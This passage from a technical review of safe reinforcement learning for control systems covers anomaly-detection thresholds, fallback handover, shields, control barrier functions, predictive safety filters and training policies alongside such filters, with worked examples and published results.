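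$$P(d>c)=\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt2}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;c\,e^{-c^2/2},$$

where erfc is the complementary error function. At $c=4.03$, or $\tau=16.3$, this is 0.001. The rule then raises one false alarm per 1,000 checks, which at ten independent checks a second means one every 100 seconds. To get only one a day, the threshold would have to be about 5.5, and some of the profiles from the displaced magnet would no longer trigger a switch.

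The actual false-alarm rate is probably higher. In a standard Gaussian, 74% of points lie within a distance of 2, so a cloud with most of its values between 2 and 4 is wider than the model assumes. Setting the threshold from held-out profiles is safer. The researchers kept 10,000 for testing, which is enough to estimate a rate of one in 1,000 but too few to estimate one in 864,000, the rate that gives one false alarm a day. The profiles also came from random variations around one setting, not from the policy's own training runs, so a profile can resemble the detector's training data even if the policy never encountered anything like it in training.

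### Choosing a threshold from costs and base rates

A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more unnecessary handovers. The best compromise depends on what each costs. Let $p$ be the probability, given the current score, that the situation is beyond the policy. If it is, the expected cost is $C_m$ with the policy in control and $C_b$ with the fallback. If it isn't, an unnecessary handover costs $C_f$. Leaving the policy in control costs $pC_m$ on average, and handing over costs $pC_b+(1-p)C_f$. Handing over is cheaper when

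$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m-C_b}.$$

Suppose an unnecessary handover delays operation by a few seconds, which we count as a loss of 1. A policy failure has a loss of 10,000, or 1,000 if the fallback is in control. The system should then hand over whenever $p$, the probability that the policy would fail, exceeds 1 in 9,001.

A score such as a Mahalanobis distance is not itself a probability. Bayes' rule converts it:

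$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}.$$

Here $q$ is the base rate, the share of all decisions that the policy cannot handle, and $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ are the relative frequencies of the score $s$ in hard and ordinary situations, respectively. Engineers can estimate $f_0$ from normal operation, but they usually have few examples for estimating $f_1$, and none of situations nobody has anticipated.

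The base rate has a large effect on how many handovers are justified. Suppose the policy can't handle 1 decision in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of these but also raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. Out of a million decisions, the detector catches 95 of the 100 that the policy can't handle and raises 9,999 false alarms among the other 999,900, so about 99% of the 10,094 handovers are unnecessary. For half of the handovers to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

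The detector may still be worth using. With the figures above, each justified handover saves 9,000 units, which outweighs the 105 unnecessary handovers that come with it. But this calculation assumes that unnecessary handovers are harmless. If the fallback brakes hard on a motorway, a false alarm can cause a crash.

Real detectors may also do much worse than this one. The best in the table above had a false-alarm rate of 12.8% at 95% detection, which at the same base rate would mean about 1,350 false alarms for each justified handover. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a maximum false-alarm rate at a required detection rate instead of asking for a "robust" detector. Engineers need an estimate of the base rate to choose those figures.

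Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. With three independent checks, a false-alarm rate of 1% falls to one in a million, while the chance that all three checks detect a real problem is still 86%. But successive observations are usually similar, so false alarms tend to come in runs and the improvement is smaller. The extra checks also delay the handover.

### CALF-Wrapper

Malaniya and colleagues take a different approach in CALF-Wrapper, whose name stands for "critic as Lyapunov function". It doesn't try to detect unfamiliar situations. It lets the policy act when the critic's value shows progress, and otherwise relies mainly on a fallback that is known to reach the goal. The system first stores the critic's value for the starting state as a benchmark. At each step:

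1. If the machine is already in the goal region, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's value for the current state exceeds the benchmark by at least $\nu$, the policy acts and this value becomes the new benchmark.
3. If the value has not risen enough, the policy still acts with probability $\rho_t$, which shrinks over time. In all other cases the fallback acts.

The guarantee requires three assumptions. From any state, the fallback must make the machine's distance to the goal region tend to zero with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The critic's value must have an upper limit $\bar v$, which engineers can impose by capping the value. The probabilities $\rho_t$ must have a finite sum.

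The proof relies on the policy acting only a finite number of times. Each time it acts because of the critic, the benchmark rises by at least $\nu$, so starting from $v_0$ this can happen at most $(\bar v-v_0)/\nu$ times. Because the $\rho_t$ have a finite sum, the policy is also chosen at random only a finite number of times, with probability 1. After the policy's last action, the fallback stays in control, so the combined system also reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds even if the critic is inaccurate.

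This theorem gives no time limit for reaching the goal. In the pendulum test described below, $\nu$ was 0.0155 and the upper limit on the critic's value was 0. If that value started at −100, the critic could in theory allow the policy to act 6,450 times, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. A second theorem gives probabilities of reaching the goal by a certain time, under stronger assumptions, including one about how quickly the fallback approaches the goal.

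The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments, running 100 episodes for each result. The table shows results for three of these environments, with well-trained policies and a cautious setting called Guarded. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Fallback alone: score, goal reached | Policy alone: score, goal reached | CALF-Wrapper: score, goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a pendulum upright | −373, 100% | −341, 77% | −203, 100% |
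| Swing up a pole on a cart | −763, 100% | −625, 92% | −481, 100% |
| Steer an underwater vehicle round a contaminated zone | −660, 100% | −539, 100% | −498, 100% |

The fallback supplied 83–85% of the actions in these tests, yet the combination had the best average score in every one. On the cart, the combination's advantage over the policy alone was not statistically significant. In the fourth environment, a robot could collect treasure on the way to its goal. CALF-Wrapper scored 33 there, compared with −30 for the fallback alone, and always reached the goal.

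With a poorly trained policy, the system still reached the goal every time under the Guarded setting, but the underwater vehicle scored −1,889, far worse than with the fallback alone. Under less cautious settings, the system could fail to reach the goal before the episode ended. When random selection put the policy in control for at least about 70% of the steps, the treasure robot ended only 6% of episodes at its goal, even with a well-trained policy.

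The researchers also added random noise to the critic's values, and the goal-reaching rate stayed at 100%. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 3 to 10 points, which is small for tasks with scores in the hundreds. Random noise is also a milder test than a critic that consistently overvalues one kind of mistake.

CALF-Wrapper does not enforce safety limits. Entering the contaminated zone lowered the underwater vehicle's score, but nothing kept the vehicle out. A car could hit a cyclist on the way to its destination and still satisfy the theorem. Malaniya and colleagues warn against reading their goal-reaching rates as safety rates. A system with safety limits needs a separate check that can overrule both the policy and the fallback.

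### Returning control to the policy

Once the fallback has control, the system needs a rule for giving it back. If the system used the same threshold in both directions and the accelerator's score hovered around 4.03, control could switch several times a second, and extremum seeking would never have time to improve the settings.

Rapid switching can also make a machine unstable even when the fallback is stable on its own. Let $V$ measure how far the machine is from its target. Suppose that each period under the policy multiplies $V$ by at most $G$, and that the fallback then reduces it at rate $\lambda$ for a time $T$. One full cycle multiplies $V$ by at most $Ge^{-\lambda T}$. This is less than 1 only if

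$$T>\frac{\ln G}{\lambda}.$$

With $G=4$ and $\lambda=0.5$ per second, the fallback must keep control for at least 2.8 seconds. If it gave control back after one second, $V$ could grow by a factor of 2.4 in each cycle, and by about 7,000 in ten cycles if nothing else intervened. Engineers call the required time a *minimum dwell time*. It should apply only to the fallback, because a minimum time for the policy would prevent the fallback from taking over in an emergency.

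Dwell times make each false alarm take control away from the policy for longer. The path-tracking robot in the previous section kept its fallback in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each handover. With a false alarm every 10 seconds of policy control, its policy would drive less than half the time. With one every 100 seconds, it would drive up to 89% of the time.

A lower threshold for returning control also helps. The accelerator could switch to extremum seeking at a distance of 4.03 and switch back only after 20 consecutive checks below 3. Under the Gaussian model, 97% of normal profiles fall below 3. If the checks were independent and ran ten times a second, control would return an average of 2.8 seconds after conditions became normal.

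But a familiar observation doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Suppose a magnet has moved permanently and extremum seeking finds new magnet strengths that restore a smooth beam. The profile may then look normal to the detector, which doesn't receive the magnet's position. Control would return to a policy trained with the magnet in its old place, the beam could deteriorate again, and the cycle would repeat. A longer dwell time would only slow the cycle. The system should also check what the policy would do next, for example by simulating its proposed settings with an updated model, and keep the fallback in control if the same fault keeps recurring.

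CALF-Wrapper limits such cycles by requiring a new best value each time the critic returns control to the policy. Its random choices can still cause rapid switching early in an episode. In the Guarded setting for the pendulum, $\rho_t$ is about $0.95^t$, so around step 14 each method has about a 50% chance of acting whenever the critic shows too little progress. A machine that can't tolerate rapid switching would need either an added dwell time or no random choices.

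For the car overtaking the van, the return rule should depend on the manoeuvre as well as on time. If the fallback takes over while the car is in the oncoming lane, it should keep control until the car is back in its own lane. If the car ends up behind the van again, the policy may propose another attempt, which must pass the usual check of the oncoming lane. After several failed attempts, the car should wait and call a remote operator.

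## Checking and correcting single actions

A safety filter changes only those actions of the learned policy that could break a stated limit, whereas a handover takes every decision away from the policy, even if only one of its actions was dangerous. Waymo uses a validation layer for a related purpose in its commercial driverless cars.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts such methods by what they do with unsafe actions. *Action replacement* substitutes a different, safe action, such as one from a fallback controller. *Action projection* looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. *Action masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. All three need a check that never passes an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

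### Shields and action masks

A shield is a filter that software computes from a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". They also supply a simplified model of how the world can respond to each action.

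Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The learned policy operates the valve and is trained to save energy.

Suppose the level is 95 litres and the policy opens the valve. A check that looks one second ahead permits this, because the level can reach at most 97. One second later, the same check permits the valve to stay open, because the level can reach at most 99. After two seconds, the system has broken no rule, but it has no safe action left. Leaving the valve open could raise the level to 101, and closing it would break the three-second rule.

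Shields avoid such dead ends by working backwards. The algorithm treats operation as a game between the controller, which picks the actions, and an opponent, which picks the worst response the model allows:

1. Start with all states that break no rule.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.

The remaining states are called the winning region. It is like the recoverable set, but assumes the best possible controller instead of one particular fallback. The shield permits an action only if every possible response keeps the system in this region. For the tank, it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain before a newly closed valve may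 open again.

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. Before the choice, it works as a mask, which sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the others:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

If a policy gives pulling out a probability of 70%, waiting 20% and creeping forward 10%, and the mask removes pulling out, waiting rises to 67% and creeping forward to 33%. The software generally has to check every action at every step, which is manageable for a short list such as the 91 actions of the Tartu cars.

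A shield placed after the policy checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. Engineers can add one to a finished policy that was trained without it. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy should rank several actions, so that the shield can select the highest-ranked safe one instead of an arbitrary substitute.

They also prove that their shield blocks an action only if some response allowed by the model could lead to a violation. But a crude model allows many responses that never happen in reality, so the shield may still be too strict. Precise models make the shield harder to compute. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build this kind of shield grows exponentially with the number of states, and even the tank game has 602.

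### Shields for continuous actions

Speeds and steering angles are continuous, so no algorithm can list them all. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) instead write the rules as inequalities between real numbers. Their simulated robot must reach a target without a map, using 23 laser distance readings. One rule forbids a right turn if any reading is below a threshold, and another limits forward movement to the free distance ahead. A further rule prevents loops by forbidding the robot from repeating roughly the same action in roughly the same place within a set number of steps.

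Each of these rules is reasonable, but together they may leave the robot with no permitted action. The researchers therefore check before operation that the rules are *realizable*, meaning that

$$\forall o\;\forall h\;\exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h).$$

For every observation $o$ and every content $h$ of the shield's memory, there must be an action $a$ that satisfies all the rules $\varphi$.

The realizability check found a fault that testing had missed. With a memory of 100 steps and a coarse grid that sorted actions into few groups, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the finest grid, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the check showed that it still could. Those 500 episodes had shown only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 0.6%. The check may also reject rules that would work in practice, because it includes states the robot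 can never reach.

The researchers then ran several policies with a version that had passed the check. The table shows results for a fully trained policy and for the same policy without its laser readings, which left it driving blind. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

| Filter | Trained policy: success, collisions | Blind policy: success, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87%, 3% | 22%, 78% |
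| Collision rules | 87%, 0% | 40%, 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90%, 0% | 47%, 1% |
| Both, choosing the safe action closest to the policy's | 92%, 0% | 69%, 1% |

The remaining collisions happened because the lasers point in only 23 directions and can miss an obstacle between them. Finding the closest safe action can also take too long, and the shield then uses any safe action it can find. Kim, Corsi and colleagues list computing time as an open problem.

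### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its permitted region. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. Suppose the state changes as $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control. The condition, as Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, write it, is

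$$\nabla h(x)^{\mathsf T}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes under the control $u$. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero at $h=0$. A common choice is a constant times $h$. Far from the edge, $h$ may therefore fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. Among the controls that satisfy this inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal:

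$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the inequality above.}$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With a single limit, the solution is an explicit formula.

Suppose a vehicle is 15 metres from an obstacle and has to keep a gap of at least 5 metres. Let $d$ be the gap and $h=d-5$, so $h$ is now 10 metres. If the software can set the speed $v$ directly, the gap shrinks at rate $v$. With a rate constant of 0.5 per second, the condition is

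$$-v+0.5\times10\ge0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le5\ \text{m/s}.$$

The policy proposes 8 m/s, and the filter reduces this to 5 m/s. A proposal of 4 m/s would pass unchanged. When the gap has shrunk to 10 metres, the limit is 2.5 m/s. A vehicle that always drives at the limit has $h=10e^{-0.5t}$, so the gap approaches 5 metres but never falls below it.

The formula assumes continuous correction, but a computer updates the speed at intervals. Driving at 5 m/s for a tenth of a second uses half a metre of the 10 available. Holding that speed for three seconds would take the vehicle 15 metres, to the obstacle. In this example, the interval must not exceed two seconds.

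A real car can't change its speed instantly. It controls its acceleration $a$, which doesn't appear in the condition above because the gap's rate of change depends only on the current speed. At 8 m/s and 15 metres, the condition requires an immediate drop to 5 m/s, which is impossible with any brake. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that a limit on position doesn't by itself ensure that there is an available control that can keep the system within it.

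One solution is to subtract the braking distance. If the car can brake at up to $b$, and the brakes act without delay, engineers can use

$$h=d-5-\frac{v^2}{2b},\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}=-v\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right).$$

With $b=6$ m/s², the braking distance from 8 m/s is 5.3 metres, which leaves $h=4.7$. The condition then becomes

$$a\le b\left(\frac{0.5\,h}{v}-1\right)=-4.25\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the filter makes the car brake at 4.25 m/s². With weaker brakes ($b=3$), the braking distance is 10.7 metres, so $h$ is negative. The car is still 15 metres from the obstacle but can no longer stop and keep the 5-metre gap.

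Finding a suitable $h$ is much harder for complex machines, especially among moving obstacles. *Backup control barrier functions* need no formula for $h$. They simulate the fallback controller from the current state and set $h$ to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside a region where the fallback controller can keep the machine safe.

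### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a complete backup plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, start from the measured state $x(k)$ and the policy's proposed control $u_L$. The filter then solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad &\|u_L-u_0\|\\
\text{subject to}\quad &x_0=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\\
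&x_i\in\mathbb X,\quad u_i\in\mathbb U\quad\text{for } i=0,\dots,N-1,\\
&x_N\in\mathcal S.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathbb X$ contains the permitted states and $\mathbb U$ the available controls. The terminal set $\mathcal S$ contains states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as standing still at a safe distance. The constraints resemble those of model predictive control, but the objective measures only how far the first control differs from the one the policy proposed, and the rest of the plan shows that a safe continuation exists.

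This filter can be less drastic than Black-Box Simplex. In the earlier example with the car 42 metres from an obstacle, Black-Box Simplex rejected the policy's proposal to accelerate at 3 m/s² and braked. A predictive filter would look for the acceleration closest to the proposed one that still leaves room to stop, which is about 1.8 m/s².

If the model is exact and a plan exists at the start, the guarantee holds, as it does for Black-Box Simplex, because the rest of a safe plan is also safe. When the solver finds no new full-length plan, the filter shortens the horizon by one step, and the rest of the old plan solves this shorter problem. If the horizon shrinks to zero, the machine has reached $\mathcal S$, and the terminal controller takes over.

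To allow for model errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. At step $i$, they reduce the limits by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the allowance for the first step, and $\rho$, which is below 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. The test used $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, which makes the limits 38% stricter at the end of a 20-step plan. The system then stays within the real limits with a chosen probability if the model errors are small enough.

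In this test, a learning algorithm had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. With the filter, it succeeded after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, and never broke a limit, whereas it did break the limits without the filter. But the researchers chose $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ by simulating random cases, so in this example the assumption that the errors are small enough rests on sampling rather than proof.

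A larger error can put the machine in a state from which no plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution because it turns limits into penalties. Its solution steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works, although the machine may exceed a limit on the way.

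### Comparing the filters

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They trained policies with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every violation, while policies without a filter kept breaking limits even after training had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and changed the fewest actions. The researchers measured both during training, so the ranking also reflects how each filter affected learning.

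In practice, projection tends to choose actions at the edge of what is safe, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors can then leave the solver with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or an MPC formulation. They don't claim that the ranking holds for more complex machines.

The 2026 comparison by Kim, Menon and colleagues gave three filters the same fallback controller. The first was the backup control barrier function. The second, *model predictive shielding*, simulates the policy for one control step and the fallback after that. If the simulated path is unsafe, the fallback acts immediately. The third, *gatekeeper*, tries many switching times to find the longest period the policy could act before the fallback takes over. It accepts every action that model predictive shielding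 accepts, because a single step is one of the periods it tries.

In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a hallway at no more than 1.5 m/s. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s, and the robot's fallback was to wait in a side pocket. In the other simulation, a car drove along a five-lane highway, and its fallback was to change to an empty lane further over.

| Filter | Hallway: policy's action unchanged | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: computing time | Highway: policy's action unchanged |
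|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms, or 1.30 ms in parallel | 100% |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. Halfway to the goal, a robot may be too far from the pocket to return in time but close enough to reach the goal, which also counts as a safe place. A filter that considers only an immediate retreat never lets the robot get that far from the pocket. On the highway, these filters also made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear.

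The averages come from only five simulated runs per scenario, and one of the researchers also helped develop gatekeeper. Because gatekeeper looks further ahead, it relies more on predictions. It can let the policy continue in a state where the fallback would fail if it took over immediately. If the obstacle then speeds up, or the policy acts differently than in the simulation, the robot may be unable to escape.

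All these filters require a model or a formal rule. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) instead trained a network to estimate each action's risk. Their filter passes low-risk actions, slightly alters moderately risky ones and hands control to a learned recovery policy when the risk is high. It reduced the collision rate from 59% to 29% in one simulated maze and from 65% to 41% in another. For a simulated robot arm reaching past an obstacle, the rate fell from 70% to zero in 100 episodes. A learned filter may be the best option when no usable model exists, but the maze results show that it can fail to prevent many collisions.

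### Limits, models and measurements

A filter enforces only the limits that engineers wrote down. A filter that checks only for collisions, or one that copies the simulator's definition of running a red light, would let the Tartu cars drive round the red-light line at an empty junction. Engineers also often write a weaker limit than people might expect. For example, Krasowski and colleagues describe "legal safety", which doesn't count collisions that other road users make unavoidable.

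The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102 within three seconds. In the barrier example, an obstacle approaching at 2 m/s would reduce the permitted speed from 5 to 3 m/s, but a filter that treats the obstacle as stationary would still allow 5 m/s.

If measurements are wrong, the system can break a limit even though the filter's calculations show no problem. If the distance sensor reads one metre too far, the vehicle in the barrier example ends up 4 metres from the obstacle while the filter computes a gap of 5. Engineers who know the largest possible error can add it to the minimum gap. This doesn't help if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether, so they also need separate evidence that the perception system is reliable.

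A filter that accounts for every possible error is more cautious. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever because its filter blocks every other action.

### Stuck without breaking a rule

Suppose the obstacle in the barrier example is the delivery van and the policy keeps proposing 8 m/s straight ahead. At every step, the filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the gap safe. The car slows down, settles 5 metres behind the van and never gets past it, even though each correction was justified.

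Mestres and colleagues analysed this problem for controllers that, without a filter, would reach their target from any starting state. With a barrier-function filter, the system can instead come to rest at points on the edge of the permitted region where the controller pushes straight against the edge and the filter exactly cancels the push. Changing $\alpha$ does not remove these points.

The shape of the obstacle affects how serious the problem is. A robot that always heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar gets stuck only if it approaches exactly in line with the pillar's centre and the goal, and a small push to one side is enough to free it. At a wide, flat wall, the robot slides along until it is opposite the goal and stays there. Pushing it sideways doesn't help, because it slides back. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which a stable resting point like this exists whichever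 stabilising controller the engineers choose. Filters can also make a system circle forever or move ever further away, although suitable settings prevent this in some classes of systems.

The blind robot in the shield experiment had the same difficulty. With only the collision rules, it neither crashed nor reached the goal in 60% of runs, typically moving back and forth until time ran out. The loop rule helped by forcing the robot to try other actions, but the rule contained no information about the way to the goal.

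A policy that makes no progress towards its goal may not trigger the filter. A delivery robot, for example, can drive round the same block all day without breaking a speed or distance limit. Malaniya and colleagues designed CALF-Wrapper to make sure that a system reaches its goal, and engineers could pass the actions it selects through a filter. But its guarantee assumes that the fallback reaches the goal, and a filter that changes the fallback's actions could prevent this. Engineers would have to prove that the fallback still reaches the goal with the filter in place.

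## Training a policy that will share control

Engineers can train a policy alone and add a filter or fallback afterwards, or they can keep the filter or fallback active during training, with or without a penalty each time it intervenes. The choice affects which states the policy visits and which of its actions get credit for a good result.

In the barrier-function example, the vehicle is 15 metres from an obstacle, and the filter allows at most 5 m/s when the policy proposes 8 m/s. If the policy trains in a simulator without the filter, the vehicle drives at 8 m/s and sometimes crashes, and the critic lowers its value for such proposals. But the policy gets little practice in the states where the filter will later put it, such as creeping towards the obstacle at the permitted speed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) cites earlier reports that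 a policy that does not account for its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, which makes the machine oscillate.

With the filter active, the vehicle drives at 5 m/s and nothing goes wrong. The training algorithm then usually records this good result as the outcome of proposing 8 m/s. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the filter passes on and $c$ is the penalty for an intervention, the critic learns

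$$Q(s,a)=Q(s,\phi(s,a))-c\quad\text{whenever }\phi(s,a)\neq a.$$

Without a penalty ($c=0$), proposals of 5, 8 and 20 m/s all have the same value because the filter corrects the unsafe ones, so training does not favor 5. With a penalty, the filter still keeps the vehicle in safe states during training, but the policy receives more reward when it keeps to the limit itself.

### Early experiments with penalties

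In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) used a simulated pendulum to compare two ways of training a policy when a fallback controller overrides its action. In the first, the algorithm trained on the fallback's replacement action as if the policy had chosen it. In the second, it trained on the policy's own action with a large penalty, and the fallback brought the episode to a safe end. They used two learning algorithms with each method and tested each policy from 1,000 starting states. The policies trained on replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every test, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised policies never did so in 500 steps. Replacement actions contain no information about what the rejected action would have caused.

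SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, also ends the episode at an intervention. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ estimate the chance of a failure if the machine takes action $a$ and the backup policy $\mu$ acts from then on. The backup takes over if

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta,$$

that is, if the proposed action is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$. The real machine continues safely under the backup, but the training data show an episode that ended with a reward of −1. The policy therefore can't collect any reward after a rescue.

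Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the trained policy $\hat\pi$ when it runs without the backup. In the simplest case they are

$$V^{*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2P}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon,\qquad F^{\hat\pi}\le F^{\mu}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $V^*$ is the return of the best safe policy, $P$ is the probability that this policy would trigger an intervention, and $F$ is a policy's probability of failure. Both probabilities give less weight to later events. The term $\varepsilon$ is the return lost through imperfect training. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $P$ is 5%, the backup's caution therefore reduces the return by at most 10% of that maximum.

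The safety bound is less useful in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$, returns can reach 100, and a policy that falls just one point short of the best return in training has $\varepsilon=1$. The bound then allows any probability of failure. The policies still ran safely without the backup in the simulated robot tasks.

### What happened when the filter was removed

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested on a larger scale whether agents come to depend on the filter. They trained ten agents for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, learning algorithm and training method, 880 in total. They then ran each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

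One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the others, set in two or three dimensions, a spacecraft started 100–150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filters enforced speed limits, including one that fell from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. Two filters switched to a backup controller, while the other two made the smallest correction needed. In each pair, one filter used a safe set defined in advance and the other simulated the backup controller.

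The pendulum agents trained with PPO did equally well with and without the filter, except those trained on replacement actions. The table shows PPO agents on the two-dimensional docking task.

| Filter | Penalty for interventions | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over a speed limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, predefined set | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Backup controller, predefined set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
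| Backup controller, simulated | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Backup controller, simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Smallest correction, predefined set | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Smallest correction, predefined set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Smallest correction, simulated | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Smallest correction, simulated | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter, that this varies with the random seed, and that a penalty makes dependence less likely. The success rates alone understate the dependence, because agents in the first row docked almost as often without the filter but exceeded a speed limit on about two thirds of their steps. Only one of the eight groups learned to keep to the limits by itself.

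The penalty may have been too small. Agents lost 0.001 points per intervention, but earned 1 point for docking and 0.0125 for every metre of approach. The penalised agents in the fourth row needed 108 corrections per attempt, so they lost only about 0.11 points. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. They got the most consistent results from agents that trained without a filter and lost points for breaking a limit, but those agents lost at least 0.1 points per violating step, at least a hundred times the penalty for an intervention.

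Some differences between rows are also probably due to chance. The researchers trained a new group of these unfiltered agents for each filter they tested. Although all the groups were trained the same way, their success rates without a filter ranged from 68% to 93%. The drops from over 90% to 34% or less are too large to be explained by chance.

In three dimensions, the penalty worked with three of the four filters. With the filter off, these agents docked 89–93% of the time and exceeded a limit on one to six steps. The fourth filter corrected nearly every action. It reduced the success rate of agents trained without a filter from 80% to 3%, which shows the risk of adding a filter only after training. Training on the filter's replacement actions produced at most 3% success in both docking tasks, and it had also failed in the pendulum experiments of Phan and colleagues. The study's other learning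 algorithm, SAC, rarely docked under any method, so its success rates are weak evidence about dependence on the filter.

### Keeping the filter in operation

Later work questioned whether a policy needs to operate without its filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that training with the filter lets the policy learn on the system that engineers will evaluate. Oh and colleagues then proved that training this way need not reduce long-run performance. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which leaves an action unchanged whenever the machine could remain safe afterwards and replaces every other action with a safe one.

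The proof compares the best policy in the filtered environment with the best safe policy. A perfect filter never alters the best safe policy's actions, so that policy earns the same return with or without the filter. Any other policy also acts safely once its actions pass through the filter, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The two best returns are therefore equal. This is consistent with SAILR's first bound, where $P$ would be zero because a perfect filter would never interrupt the best safe policy.

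In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the filtered policies caused no safety violations during training and ended up performing as well as the unfiltered ones or better. But real filters usually block some safe actions, and the theorem applies only to policies that keep using the filter they were trained with.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a contest between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a 5.2-metre field, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force failures, then trained the playing policy with this filter in place and kept it for the matches. In simulation, the system won more often than eight methods that train a single policy for both safety and winning,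 over 3,900 trials per pairing. Their proof that no opponent can exploit such a policy assumes perfect filters and opponents that also act safely, so it would not cover a driver who is willing to risk a crash.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested what a filter contributes during training. Its policies choose each control and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, training without the filter and its penalty shortened the wait from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, and the system strayed further from its target. The experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

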